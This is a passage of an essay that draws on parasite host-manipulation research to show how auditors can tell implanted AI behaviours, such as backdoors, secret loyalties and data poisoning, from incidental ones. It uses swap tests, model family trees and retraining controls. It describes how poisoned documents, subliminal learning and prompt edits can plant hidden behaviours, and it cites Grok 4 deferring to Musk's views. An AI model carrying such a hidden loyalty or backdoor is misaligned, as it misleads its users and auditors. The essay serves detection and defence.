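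For the predation test, the researchers put the same mixture of fish into two pens in a lagoon and covered one with netting that kept birds out. They counted the fish again after 20 days.

| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Put into each pen | 95 | 53 |
| Left in the netted pen | 91 | 50 |
| Left in the open pen | 44 | 49 |
| Estimated number eaten | 47 of 91 | 1 of 50 |

Some fish escaped or died in the netted pen, where birds couldn't reach them, and the last row subtracts those losses. In a simple comparison, infected fish were about 26 times as likely to be eaten as uninfected fish. That understates the difference, because the birds had fewer infected fish left to catch as the days went by. A simulation that allowed for this gave a figure of 31 times. Lafferty and Morris got a more cautious estimate of ten times by assuming no background losses.

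The size of the ratio depends on the one uninfected fish that the birds ate. If they had eaten two, the simple ratio would have dropped to 13. The pattern among the infected fish is more robust, since birds ate 10 of the 45 with lighter infections and 37 of the 46 with heavier ones. The infected and uninfected fish came from different marshes and might have differed in other ways, but a difference between marshes can't explain why birds ate more of the heavily infected fish than of the lightly infected fish from the same marsh.

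The fourfold difference found in 1996 could have arisen because fish with odd habits pick up more flukes. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, raised killifish from eggs and infected them repeatedly. The brain fluke increased conspicuous behaviour 1.8-fold, so infection does cause the change, though the effect was smaller than in 1996. A second fluke, which lives in muscle and also needs to reach a bird, increased it 2.5-fold. They did not measure predation, so the evidence that the fluke gains from the behaviour still comes from the two pens.

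Killifish are also an extreme case. A fourfold change in their movement went with a roughly thirtyfold change in their risk of being eaten, although an earlier model of Lafferty's had put the maximum at tenfold. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) cite a review of eight other studies in which parasites raised predation by a factor of between 1.62 and 7.5. An auditor might conclude from the killifish that the size of a behaviour poorly predicts its value to somebody.

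The gain doesn't have to involve a predator. In *Survival of the feces*, Finnerty, Shine and Brown (2018) gave some cane toads in Australia a drug that kills lungworms and compared them with toads that kept theirs. The infected toads chose warmer places, defecated in wetter ones and produced moister droppings. Warmth made the worms produce more eggs, and moisture kept the larvae alive. A benefit test is useful here because sick animals often seek warmth to fight an infection, but doing so is a poor defence if it helps the worm. Finnerty and colleagues conclude that the worms are probably manipulating the toads. That goes a little too far, since a host's best response to infection can also help the parasite, as it did in Jensen and colleagues' model of the young fish.

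### The missing cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is the most famous supposed manipulator, but there is better evidence that it changes its host's behaviour than that it gains from the change. Healthy laboratory rats avoid corners that smell of cat urine, even after generations without cats. Infected rats don't, and some prefer those corners. Yet according to *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, nobody knew in 2021 whether cats eat infected rodents more often than healthy ones.

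Researchers also disagree about how to describe the change. Some find that infection removes the fear of cats and changes little else. Others find a general loss of caution, in which infected rats explore more, take more risks and enter traps more readily. A third group finds something closer to ordinary sickness with many symptoms. The same review attributes much of the disagreement to the animals and parasites used, since effects tend to be narrow with mild strains in outbred rats and broad with virulent strains in inbred mice.

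*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* reports that infected mice lose their fear broadly, not just of cats. This may get them eaten by owls, in which the parasite can't reproduce sexually. The paper argues that the broad effect could still benefit the parasite, which can also spread without sexual reproduction when other animals eat or scavenge infected prey. That may well be right, but if a narrow and a broad loss of fear both count as benefits, the behaviour can no longer be evidence against manipulation. Testing the hypothesis then requires counting how many infected rodents are eaten, and by which animals.

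Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013) argue in *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii* that if the parasite can maintain itself through transmission routes that don't involve cats, selection for getting into cats may have been too weak to produce manipulation. They also found the evidence that changes in host behaviour improve transmission to cats unconvincing.

The closest thing to a count so far is a Swiss study, *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals* (Pardo Gil, Hegglin and colleagues, 2023). It found the parasite in 7 of 63 water voles that cats had brought home and in none of 48 that people had trapped, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. However, five of the seven infected voles came from one village, Finstersee, and the other two from another, Oey, while the trapped voles came from in and around Geneva and Zurich,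 mostly in different years. The cats may have caught more infected voles because infection was more common where those cats lived. The study also found that both groups carried a tapeworm that spreads through cat faeces, which shows that cats had been at both sets of sites, but not that *Toxoplasma* was equally common at them. If infected voles are easier to trap, as some rat studies suggest, the comparison would understate the difference. The result gives the manipulation hypothesis some support, but much weaker support than a side-by-side comparison in two pens could give.

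In *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids*, Gering, Laubach and colleagues (2021) used three decades of field records from Kenya and found that hyena cubs infected with the parasite went closer to lions than uninfected cubs did. They knew the cause of death for 11 hyenas tested as cubs. Lions had killed all five of the infected ones and one of the six others. Across 33 hyenas of mixed ages, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Lions rarely eat the hyenas they kill, so the parasite may gain nothing from these deaths. Gering and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that manipulation which evolved in rodents also affects hyenas, without benefiting the parasite.

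None of this has done much harm to the parasite's reputation, and *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* still calls the parasite "a canonical example". People can accept a plausible account of who benefits in place of a measurement for a long time.

### Secret loyalties and the swap test

In the AI version of the test, a beneficiary takes the place of the parasite. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and the people who use, run or audit it haven't been told. The beneficiary of a secret loyalty is called the principal, and could be a government, a company or one executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) uses much the same definition.

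The agenda sorts these loyalties by how often they become active and how much the model decides for itself. The narrowest kind is close to an ordinary backdoor, in which a password triggers a fixed response. In the broadest kind, the model would look for chances to help the principal in every conversation and choose how to do so. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency for this, but thought they might acquire them soon.

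The definition of a secret loyalty includes intent, so measuring who benefits from a behaviour cannot establish one by itself. An auditor can still find out whether a model favours somebody. For example, an assistant that helps small businesses choose software might seem to recommend one company, Arden, too often.

Before running any further tests, the auditor should record Arden as the suspected beneficiary. The auditor should then record how Arden would benefit from the behaviour in real use. Arden gains only if real customers ask for recommendations and act on them, so a bias that appears only under strange test prompts does not benefit it.

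Then the auditor can estimate the gain:

G = N · (p₁ − p₀) · v − C

N is the number of real conversations where the question comes up, p₁ is how often the model recommends Arden, and p₀ is how often it would without the suspected cause. v is the value of each extra recommendation, and C is the cost of arranging the bias, including the risk of being caught. With 100,000 conversations a year, a rise from 20% to 30% and a profit of $5 per extra recommendation, Arden gains $50,000 before costs. A large company would be unlikely to risk a scandal for that, but a small one might. Biologists also have to subtract losses from gains. Heil argues that the outcome that matters is the parasite's net fitness, which a predation test only partly measures.

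The most informative step is the last one. The auditor replaces Arden's name with those of comparable companies, leaves everything else in the prompt alone, and sees whether the effect follows the name. If Arden is nothing special, it should come out on top of a group of k + 1 equally matched names with probability

1/(k + 1)

Arden has a one-in-five chance of leading by luck when compared with four alternatives, and a one-in-twenty chance when compared with nineteen. The size of the lead also matters, and the auditor needs enough repetitions to measure it.

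The result depends heavily on which names count as comparable. A famous company appears more often in training text than an obscure one, usually with more praise and more complaints. Politicians differ in party and country as well as fame, and if the model favours three politicians from the same party, the auditor has found a party leaning rather than loyalty to a person. The agenda recommends this kind of comparison, using a list of likely principals and matched controls, though it warns that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that when auditors who already knew what to look for swapped in other names, the true beneficiary mostly stood out, but models with no such loyalty sometimes looked loyal too.

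A clear result would rule out general incompetence, since a model that is bad at recommending software should be bad at it for every company. It wouldn't rule out a bias the model learned from enthusiastic reviews.

### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each request, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. On that account, somebody implanted the behaviour through the prompt without changing the model's weights, so xAI could undo it by editing some text.

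The benefit test works poorly in this case. The obvious beneficiaries are people who wanted the claim to spread, and Musk, who was born in South Africa, had publicly made similar claims. But the remarks were so out of place that users noticed at once, and most of the attention went to the malfunction. An auditor would probably have estimated a net loss and concluded that nobody had planned the behaviour. Looking for the beneficiary would have been no more reliable, because xAI did not publicly name the person who made the change, and someone who wanted to embarrass the company could also have had a motive.

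Swapping in other countries would have been a more useful test. If Grok raised South Africa everywhere but never raised comparable claims about other countries, a directed change would be a better explanation than a general fault. Even so, the evidence for a cause came from xAI's own account of what had happened to the prompt.

Two months later, the newer Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and said it emerged from the model's knowledge of its own origins. Musk was the apparent beneficiary both times, but by xAI's account only the earlier behaviour came from a deliberate change. A swap test on Grok 4 could easily have picked out Musk from a list of executives even if nobody had planted a loyalty to him. Both explanations call for some caution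 because xAI has an interest in how people see the two behaviours.

### The Pravda network

Everybody agrees on who benefits when chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. It attributed this to a deliberate effort to fill the material that chatbots draw on with such claims, a practice usually called "LLM grooming".

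In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found much less. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. They blamed data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search finds mostly propaganda.

Part of the gap between a third and 5% probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, including one that took the claim for granted and one that asked for help spreading it. Those are reasonable ways to find out how a chatbot could be misused, but they don't show what an ordinary user would see.

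Russia gains under both explanations, so asking who gains can't settle the dispute. Proving that somebody put the articles online deliberately doesn't help either, since nobody doubts it. It is still unclear whether the volume of articles changed the answers, or whether one article would have had the same effect where the chatbots could find nothing else. Some of the chatbots also linked to Pravda pages, which suggests that they found the claims by searching the web while answering. If so, the problem would be with their sources, and the models themselves may not have learned anything from the network.

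A version of the swap test might separate the explanations. Researchers could collect false claims that are equally obscure and lacking in good coverage, some helping Russia and others helping another country or nobody in particular. If chatbots repeat all of them at the same rate, the shortage of sources is enough to explain the problem. If they repeat the network's claims more often, and the rate rises with the number of copies the network has published, the seeding has its own effect.

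Souly and colleagues show that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a behaviour, which makes grooming more plausible than it sounds. But their trigger had no other text competing with it, whereas most of the network's claims compete with ordinary reporting. Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, because a propagandist who wants to influence chatbots should target subjects that nobody else covers. Judging by the published figures, data voids seem to explain most of what ordinary users would have seen.

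### Benefits without a plan, and plans without a benefit

Almost any behaviour helps someone, so an auditor who asks only whether anyone gains will almost always find that someone does. Insecure code helps attackers, for example, and a refusal helps a rival product. A stricter test requires a particular beneficiary, a plausible route to the gain, and an effect that disappears when the auditor changes the beneficiary's name. Few accidental behaviours would meet all three conditions, though Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's views might have.

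Developers need separate treatment because they gain from many quirks. Flattery may keep users coming back, and a model that speaks well of its maker's products is free advertising. It is easy to add the developer to the list of suspects but harder to interpret its gain, because a company that rewards its model for pleasing users will get some flattery whether or not it wants it, and the gain looks the same either way. Records of what the company rewarded, and of what it did once it knew about the behaviour, are better evidence of intent.

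A behaviour may have been implanted even if nobody seems to gain from it. The attacker may have misjudged what it would do, as perhaps happened with the Grok prompt. The behaviour may also be a trial run, with a harmless payload chosen to test whether the poison survives training. Pliny the Liberator, who wrote publicly about getting around R1's guardrails, may have wanted little more than to show that it could be done. A low estimate of G should therefore count against an implant only if the auditor has some reason to think that the attacker was competent and wanted the obvious benefit.

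People can also profit from a behaviour they did nothing to cause. Coding models sometimes invent names for nonexistent software packages, and security researchers have warned that a criminal could publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for programmers to install it. The behaviour would still be incidental, even though the criminal gained from it. Timing can help distinguish implanted behaviours from incidental ones. Someone who prepared to exploit a behaviour before the model was trained probably knew it was coming, while someone who began after the public had noticed it may just be an opportunist.

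### Named before or found afterwards

Before Lafferty and Morris put any fish in the lagoon, they knew that the fluke had to get into a bird, so their prediction would have failed if the birds had eaten infected and uninfected fish equally. An auditor who names Arden before the swap also makes a prediction that can fail. If Arden then comes out ahead of all nineteen well-matched companies, either the model treats it differently from the others or it came first by luck, which would happen one time in twenty.

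If the auditor instead tests twenty companies and accuses whichever scores highest, the result is weak evidence for the same reason that a trigger found by scanning is. It is still a useful lead. To get a result with the strength of a prediction, the auditor can write down that company's name and then repeat the test with new prompts and a new set of comparable companies.

The auditor's reason for choosing the name also matters. A tip from an employee, or a payment to somebody with access to the training data, gives the auditor grounds for suspicion from outside the model, and a successful swap then confirms the suspicion. A successful swap is weaker evidence if the auditor chose the name because it is often in the news. Training data contains more text about such people and companies than about others, so their names are the most likely to have an effect that nobody planted.

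## The same behaviour in separate models

The swap test can be run on a single model, but Poulin's criterion of independent origins needs several cases because it concerns convergence. Unrelated parasites that face the same obstacle sometimes evolve the same manipulation. Poulin has estimated that host manipulation evolved at least 20 separate times. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* is consistent with this, since the worms' evolutionary relationships did little to constrain how they changed their hosts.

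Herbison, Evans and colleagues (2019) explain in *A molecular war* that convergence counts as evidence because different parasites are very unlikely to cause identical side effects in widely different hosts.

### Two kinds of worm that need water

Hairworms and mermithid worms grow up inside insects and other small land animals. They must come out into water or very wet ground, or they dry out and cannot reproduce. They belong to different phyla, the broadest groups in animal classification, but both send their hosts into water.

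*Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* (2002) reports two years of observations at an open-air swimming pool, where insects of nine species jumped into the water and hairworms then emerged from them. In experiments, infected crickets were more likely to enter water than uninfected ones. The infected crickets didn't seem to detect water from far away. They probably wandered erratically until they reached it, then went in.

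To test whether crickets infected with hairworms enter water because they are thirsty, Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*, compared infected crickets with healthy ones that had gone without water. Both groups interacted with water more than ordinary crickets did, but the thirsty ones put their heads in and the infected ones went in completely. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins in the crickets' blood, and thirst changed the levels of 17 others.

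Herbison, Evans and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's go swimming* that European earwigs, which normally never enter open water, readily do so when carrying an adult mermithid worm. Immature worms did not seem to have this effect.

Hairworms and mermithids belong to different phyla, but the two phyla are sister groups, so a common ancestor could in principle have passed the ability down to both. That seems unlikely, because mermithids are nematodes, and most other nematodes lack the ability and would all have had to lose it. Still, Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026) call the convergence only "apparent" in *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*.

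It is less clear whether the worms use the same method. For *A molecular war*, researchers dissected 2,538 sandhoppers and 1,302 earwigs to find 69 infected animals, then compared brains from hosts with mature worms, young worms and no worms. In both species, infection disturbed proteins involved in energy use and in the connections between nerve cells. Earlier studies had found similar disturbances in crickets and grasshoppers with hairworms. But two of the four earwigs with mature worms had brains much like those of earwigs with young worms, and the team regrouped them after seeing this. These categories of protein are also so broad that almost any change in behaviour might involve them.

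Li and Poulin (2025) found less agreement in a wider comparison, *Alteration of host gene and protein expression by manipulative parasites*, which reviewed 23 pairings of host and parasite. Genes or proteins that affect nerve signalling changed in 17 of the hosts, but beyond that there was no clear convergence. Even hosts that seek water may do so for different reasons. One mermithid makes its sandhopper host's body fluids more concentrated, which may make the host thirsty, but thirst doesn't explain why crickets with hairworms seek water.

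Li and Poulin recommend looking for convergence in mechanisms, since one mechanism can produce different behaviour in different hosts. But different mechanisms with the same result can also be good evidence of adaptation, because they make it less likely that the worms inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor, or that every host has the same built-in reaction to a large worm.

### Why the criterion may reverse for AI

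Convergence is evidence that some pressure acted on every lineage. For the worms, this was the need to reach water. For language models, the shared pressures come mostly from ordinary training. Developers use much of the same web text, and they reward answers that people like, which is probably why chatbots from several companies flatter their users. Tao and colleagues' natural triggers often worked on image models with different architectures because those models had learned from the same pictures.

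For an auditor, the criterion roughly reverses. An attacker who gets inside one company has usually not got inside its rivals, so a quirk shared by independently trained models is probably incidental, while a quirk in only one model may be an implant. It may also be an accident, because every developer has private data and rewards that can produce quirks other models don't share. The goblin habit, for example, was an accident peculiar to OpenAI's models.

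The exception is a poisoned source that several developers all used. Suppose that k developers each face a chance a that somebody separately plants the behaviour in their model, and that there is a chance s that somebody has planted it in a source they all share. If poison in the shared source always works, the chance that all k models carry the implant is

s + (1 − s) · aᵏ

Suppose a is 1% and s is 0.1%. With three developers, separate attacks would all succeed about one time in a million, while an attack through the shared source would succeed one time in a thousand. An auditor who suspects an implant in three companies' models should therefore first look for something all three used, and only then consider separate attacks.

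Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to affect small and large models alike. One batch on the public web could therefore in principle affect several developers' models, if it got through their filters. Every chatbot that can read the web can also access the Pravda network's articles.

### Glitch tokens

Two developers who have no contact with each other can still build related models. They may train on the same web pages, or on text that another company's model generated. They may also start from the same base model (a pretrained model that others build on) or use the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it.

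Tokenisers cause a quirk that looks much like a backdoor. Developers usually build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. Some strings are common enough in that collection to get their own token but hardly appear in the training data, so the model learns almost nothing about them. When one of these "glitch tokens" appears in a prompt, the model may produce garbled or unrelated text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for these tokens in a wide range of models and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

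The best-known example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo confirmed it in both GPT-J and Phi-2, which different organisations developed independently. Both models use the tokeniser from OpenAI's older GPT-2. An auditor who didn't know this might well suspect a common attacker after finding that both models react strangely to the same meaningless string.

The quirk depends on a mismatch between a model's training data and the text used to build its tokeniser, so a family tree that recorded only tokenisers would predict it badly. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2 itself, probably because GPT-2's training data was closer to the text behind the tokeniser. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection of text as its tokeniser, and only 10 of the 993 tokens that Land and Bartolo tested in it were under-trained. OLMo used the same tokeniser as GPT-NeoX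 but different training data, and it had 178.

Models with the same tokeniser share some but not all of their glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found 1,827 glitch tokens common to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, a similarity of 65%. The similarity between two Llama 2 chat models of different sizes was 34%.

Newer models have glitch tokens too. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It counted any token that a model failed to repeat, spell or measure correctly, a much looser test than Land and Bartolo's. About 15% of the vocabulary failed across ten models. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when there was a space after "fort". Feeding the models the same text as a different sequence of tokens repaired 85% of the failures on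 average, without changing the models, so most of these failures depend on how the tokeniser splits the text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Glitch tokens are visible strings that an auditor can look for. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, a kind of inheritance that an auditor could easily miss when reading the data.

The researchers began with a "teacher" model that had some trait, such as a fondness for owls. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers and asked it about its preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a version with colours. The teacher is instructed that its favourite colour is emerald, and the student never sees those instructions. The effect has occurred if the student becomes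 more likely to name emerald as its favourite.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this failed when teacher and student started from different weights. A simplified version of their explanation needs only a little algebra. Let d be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and suppose the student still has the original weights. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards copying the teacher's output, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between that change and the teacher's own is

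d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher. It moves the student some way in the same direction whenever d affects the outputs at all, even if those outputs are only numbers. If the models start from different weights, each has its own J, and the argument no longer holds.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the relationship between teacher and student matters, using small models from the Pythia family. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage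 points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. Some of the training also damaged the students' general language ability, so the size of these effects may not carry over to commercial models. Other experiments in 2026 found transfer between different model families, so a shared base model is not necessary.

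It is hard to say where in the numbers the trait is. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models. In larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. An auditor reading any of these datasets would find nothing about animals.

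Implanted behaviours can spread by the same route. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models can pick up backdoors from a teacher's unrelated data, although the students never fully matched their teachers. A company that trains on another model's harmless-looking output could therefore acquire a backdoor that someone planted in that model or an earlier one. Blaming the company would be wrong, and searching its data for the trigger would probably be useless.

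### Drawing the family tree

An auditor needs to know how the models are related before treating a shared behaviour as evidence. A family tree of the models should include each one's base model, tokeniser and main data sources, with dates, and any other models whose output it learned from. A model can have several parents. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, started from other companies' weights and learned from R1's answers. Parasites can also get genes from outside their own line of descent. Li and Poulin mention evidence that a hairworm acquired genes from another species in this way, which is called horizontal transfer.

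The auditor should draw the models' family tree before checking which models have the behaviour. Otherwise the auditor can too easily find a connection between whichever models turn out to have it. Biologists avoid a similar circularity by building their trees from DNA and then mapping the manipulation onto them. Outside auditors often lack the records needed to draw the tree, but harmless quirks can partly replace them. For example, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM2 all have a nearly identical odd token, a fragment of programming code beginning "ForCanBeConverted", which strongly suggests that their vocabularies have a common source.

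Next, the auditor gives every model the same test and checks which branch the behaviour follows. Suppose two of four coding assistants recommend an obscure encryption library called Quill.

| Model | Base model | Additional data | Recommends Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | North | Forum archive | Yes |
| Birch | North | Textbooks | No |
| Cedar | South | Forum archive | Yes |
| Elm | South | Textbooks | No |

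The behaviour appears in the models trained on the forum archive, whichever base model they use, so it has one origin even though two companies' models are affected. If only Cedar had recommended Quill, the auditor would look at Cedar's private training and at who had access to it. If all four models had recommended it, the cause would probably be something wider, and might simply be that Quill is good.

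Four models are too few to settle it, however. There are six ways to pick two models out of four, and four of those pairs match a branch of this tree (North, South, the archive or the textbooks), so a match would turn up by luck two times in three. The auditor can predict that models that used the archive will recommend Quill, then test six more models, three of which used it. If exactly those three recommend Quill, luck would produce that match only one time in twenty.

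A "no" in the last column is also less reliable than a "yes", because later training may have hidden the habit and some models are poor at picking up traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that transfer between two models could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In the colour experiments, a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes raised the student's liking for a different colour more than for the teacher's own.

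If the archive still seems to be the cause, the auditor can read what it contains about Quill. Praise from many long-standing members over ten years would suggest an incidental habit. Hundreds of posts from new accounts in a single week would look much more like poisoning, and then models trained on an older copy of the archive shouldn't have the habit. Even then, Quill's makers may only have been advertising to programmers, without considering what a language model would learn from the posts.

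## Experiments that trace a behaviour to its cause

Reading the forum archive might suggest why two models recommend Quill, but showing that the archive is the cause requires removing it and checking whether the models stop recommending Quill. Parasitologists also need experiments of this kind, and a recent one with wasps shows that even a crude control can reveal a lot.

The paper wasp *Polistes dominula* can carry an insect parasite, *Xenos vesparum*, in its abdomen. Infected workers leave their nests and gather in groups, where the parasites mate. The workers survive the winter and later join other colonies, where the parasite can infect the young. In *Zombies without puppeteers*, the biologist Philip Starks describes an experiment in which students in his laboratory tried to measure how much energy a wasp spends fighting the parasite. The students put 2 mm pieces of sterile nylon into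 the abdomens of healthy workers and expected the wasps to use more energy. The wasps seemed to use less, and some left their nests.

At each of 13 nests, the team gave one worker an implant and another a sham treatment, in which they anaesthetised, weighed and prodded the wasp but implanted nothing. Six of the 13 wasps with implants deserted their nests, compared with one of the 13 sham-treated wasps.

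Starks uses this to separate passive manipulation, in which the parasite only benefits from the host's own response, from active manipulation, in which it produces a specific signal that directs the host's behaviour. Nylon can't produce a signal, so the first steps of the "zombie" behaviour don't require one. The later steps may not either, since some healthy females also leave their nests early, gather, overwinter and turn up at other wasps' nests in spring. But the real parasite could still send signals that prolong or strengthen the response.

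The data are limited. An old presentation slide gives a 4% probability that chance would produce such a difference in desertions, but nobody has found the original calculation. A standard exact test that ignores the pairing of the wasps gives about 7%. The energy measurements survive only as an image and some notes. The sham-treated wasps also had no puncture wound, so the wound alone might have caused the others to desert.

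Starks proposes experiments to deal with this. One would compare a puncture with an implant that stays in, and another would move the implant to a different part of the abdomen. A third would apply the parasite's secretions without any implant. The most ambitious would compare gene activity in the brains of infected wasps, wasps with nylon implants, sham-treated wasps and healthy wasps that leave of their own accord. Starks also suggests looking at dose, because a passive response should appear once the injury is bad enough and then level off, while an active signal might have a stronger effect with more parasites.

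### The same controls for a model

Most of these experiments have a counterpart in AI, though they require very different kinds of access.

| Experiment on the model | Wasp equivalent | Access needed | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the suspect data | A wasp without the parasite | All the training data, the training code and the computing power | If the behaviour disappears, it needed that data. If it stays, something else is enough to produce it. |
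| Retrain without the same amount of other data | The sham treatment | The same | If the behaviour disappears here too, the suspect data isn't special. |
| Train on harmless data of the same form | The nylon implant | A copy of the model from before the suspect training | If the behaviour appears anyway, the harmful content isn't needed. |
| Vary the amount of suspect data | The number of parasites | The same copy and the suspect data | If the behaviour strengthens with the amount, the data probably contributes to it. |
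| Test an earlier, clean version | The wasp before infection | Permission to query that version | If it has the behaviour already, the later training didn't introduce it. |
| Test similar models that never had the data | Healthy wasps that leave anyway | Permission to query those models | If they behave the same way, ordinary training may be enough. |

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports an experiment with both kinds of retraining. Nautiyal taught a small language model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples taught the association, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the answers containing "QZXBT". In three runs, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Retraining without the same number of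 other answers did not change that share.

This is good evidence that those answers contributed to the behaviour. But in the first run, about 65% of the test prompts still produced the word after the answers were removed, because the supervised examples had already taught the model much of the habit. An auditor who expected the behaviour to disappear might have wrongly concluded that the data played no part.

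A behaviour with many sources can survive more thorough removal of training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as the link between Warsaw and Poland. They then trained a second model without the sentences that linked the two halves of those facts, and without many of the sentences that mentioned only one half. The second model still got roughly 60% of the facts right.

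Results also vary between retraining runs. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. That range is wider than the effect of removing the data, so an auditor who retrained only once could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the removal.

Training on harmless data of the same form has already been a useful control in research on emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) notes that secure code did not make the models in the original study broadly misaligned, so training on code isn't enough to cause the misalignment. The sham operation is a similar control, since desertion after it would have shown that handling was enough to cause desertion.

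The dose test is less informative for models than Starks hopes it will be for wasps. A threshold would suggest passive manipulation in a wasp, but deliberately planted backdoors can have thresholds too. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. An auditor can vary the dose to check that the data affects the behaviour, but the shape of the response is weak evidence of whether anybody planned the behaviour.

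### Following the goblins back

OpenAI's account of its models' goblin metaphors is the most complete public trace of an incidental behaviour. The investigation began when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and use of "goblin" by much more. OpenAI did not yet know why, and the behaviour didn't seem alarming.

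The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found it concentrated in the Nerdy personality. This left two explanations. The personality's written instruction asked for playful language, which might have been enough by itself to make the model mention goblins, or training with that instruction might have changed the model.

OpenAI tested whether the Nerdy reward favoured creature words by comparing answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without those words. This was a reasonably well-matched control. The reward favoured creature words in about three quarters of the datasets, whereas a reward unrelated to creatures should have favoured them in about half. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the preference, but reinforcement learning can turn a small preference into a strong habit.

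The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, so it couldn't directly explain goblins elsewhere. Because mentions rose in parallel inside and outside that setting, OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy setting to the others, and that reused answers could then reinforce it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy instruction can't have been the whole cause.

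OpenAI's account doesn't include a retraining control, which would compare two models trained identically except for the Nerdy reward. The company applied several fixes, so a later fall in mentions of goblins couldn't show which fix mattered most. Mentions did fall after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but perhaps only because people had stopped using it. Still, the explanation is convincing because usage figures, reward scores and training data all support it.

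An outside auditor could have counted the goblins, and perhaps noticed that they clustered in one personality, but would have needed the company's records to get any further. Even those records trace the behaviour only to the reward. If an employee had secretly adjusted the reward to favour goblins, the usage figures and the scores would have looked much the same. The reason to call the habit incidental is that OpenAI knew what it had designed the reward for, and nobody had an obvious motive to make it favour goblins.

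### Finding the data responsible

Researchers can use retraining only to test a cause they already suspect. To find candidates, they use training-data attribution, which ranks training examples by how much they probably contributed to a behaviour. Many attribution methods use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. If an example would change the weights in much the same way as training on the behaviour itself, it probably made the behaviour more likely.

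An influence function turns this into a number. For a training example z and an output q,

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

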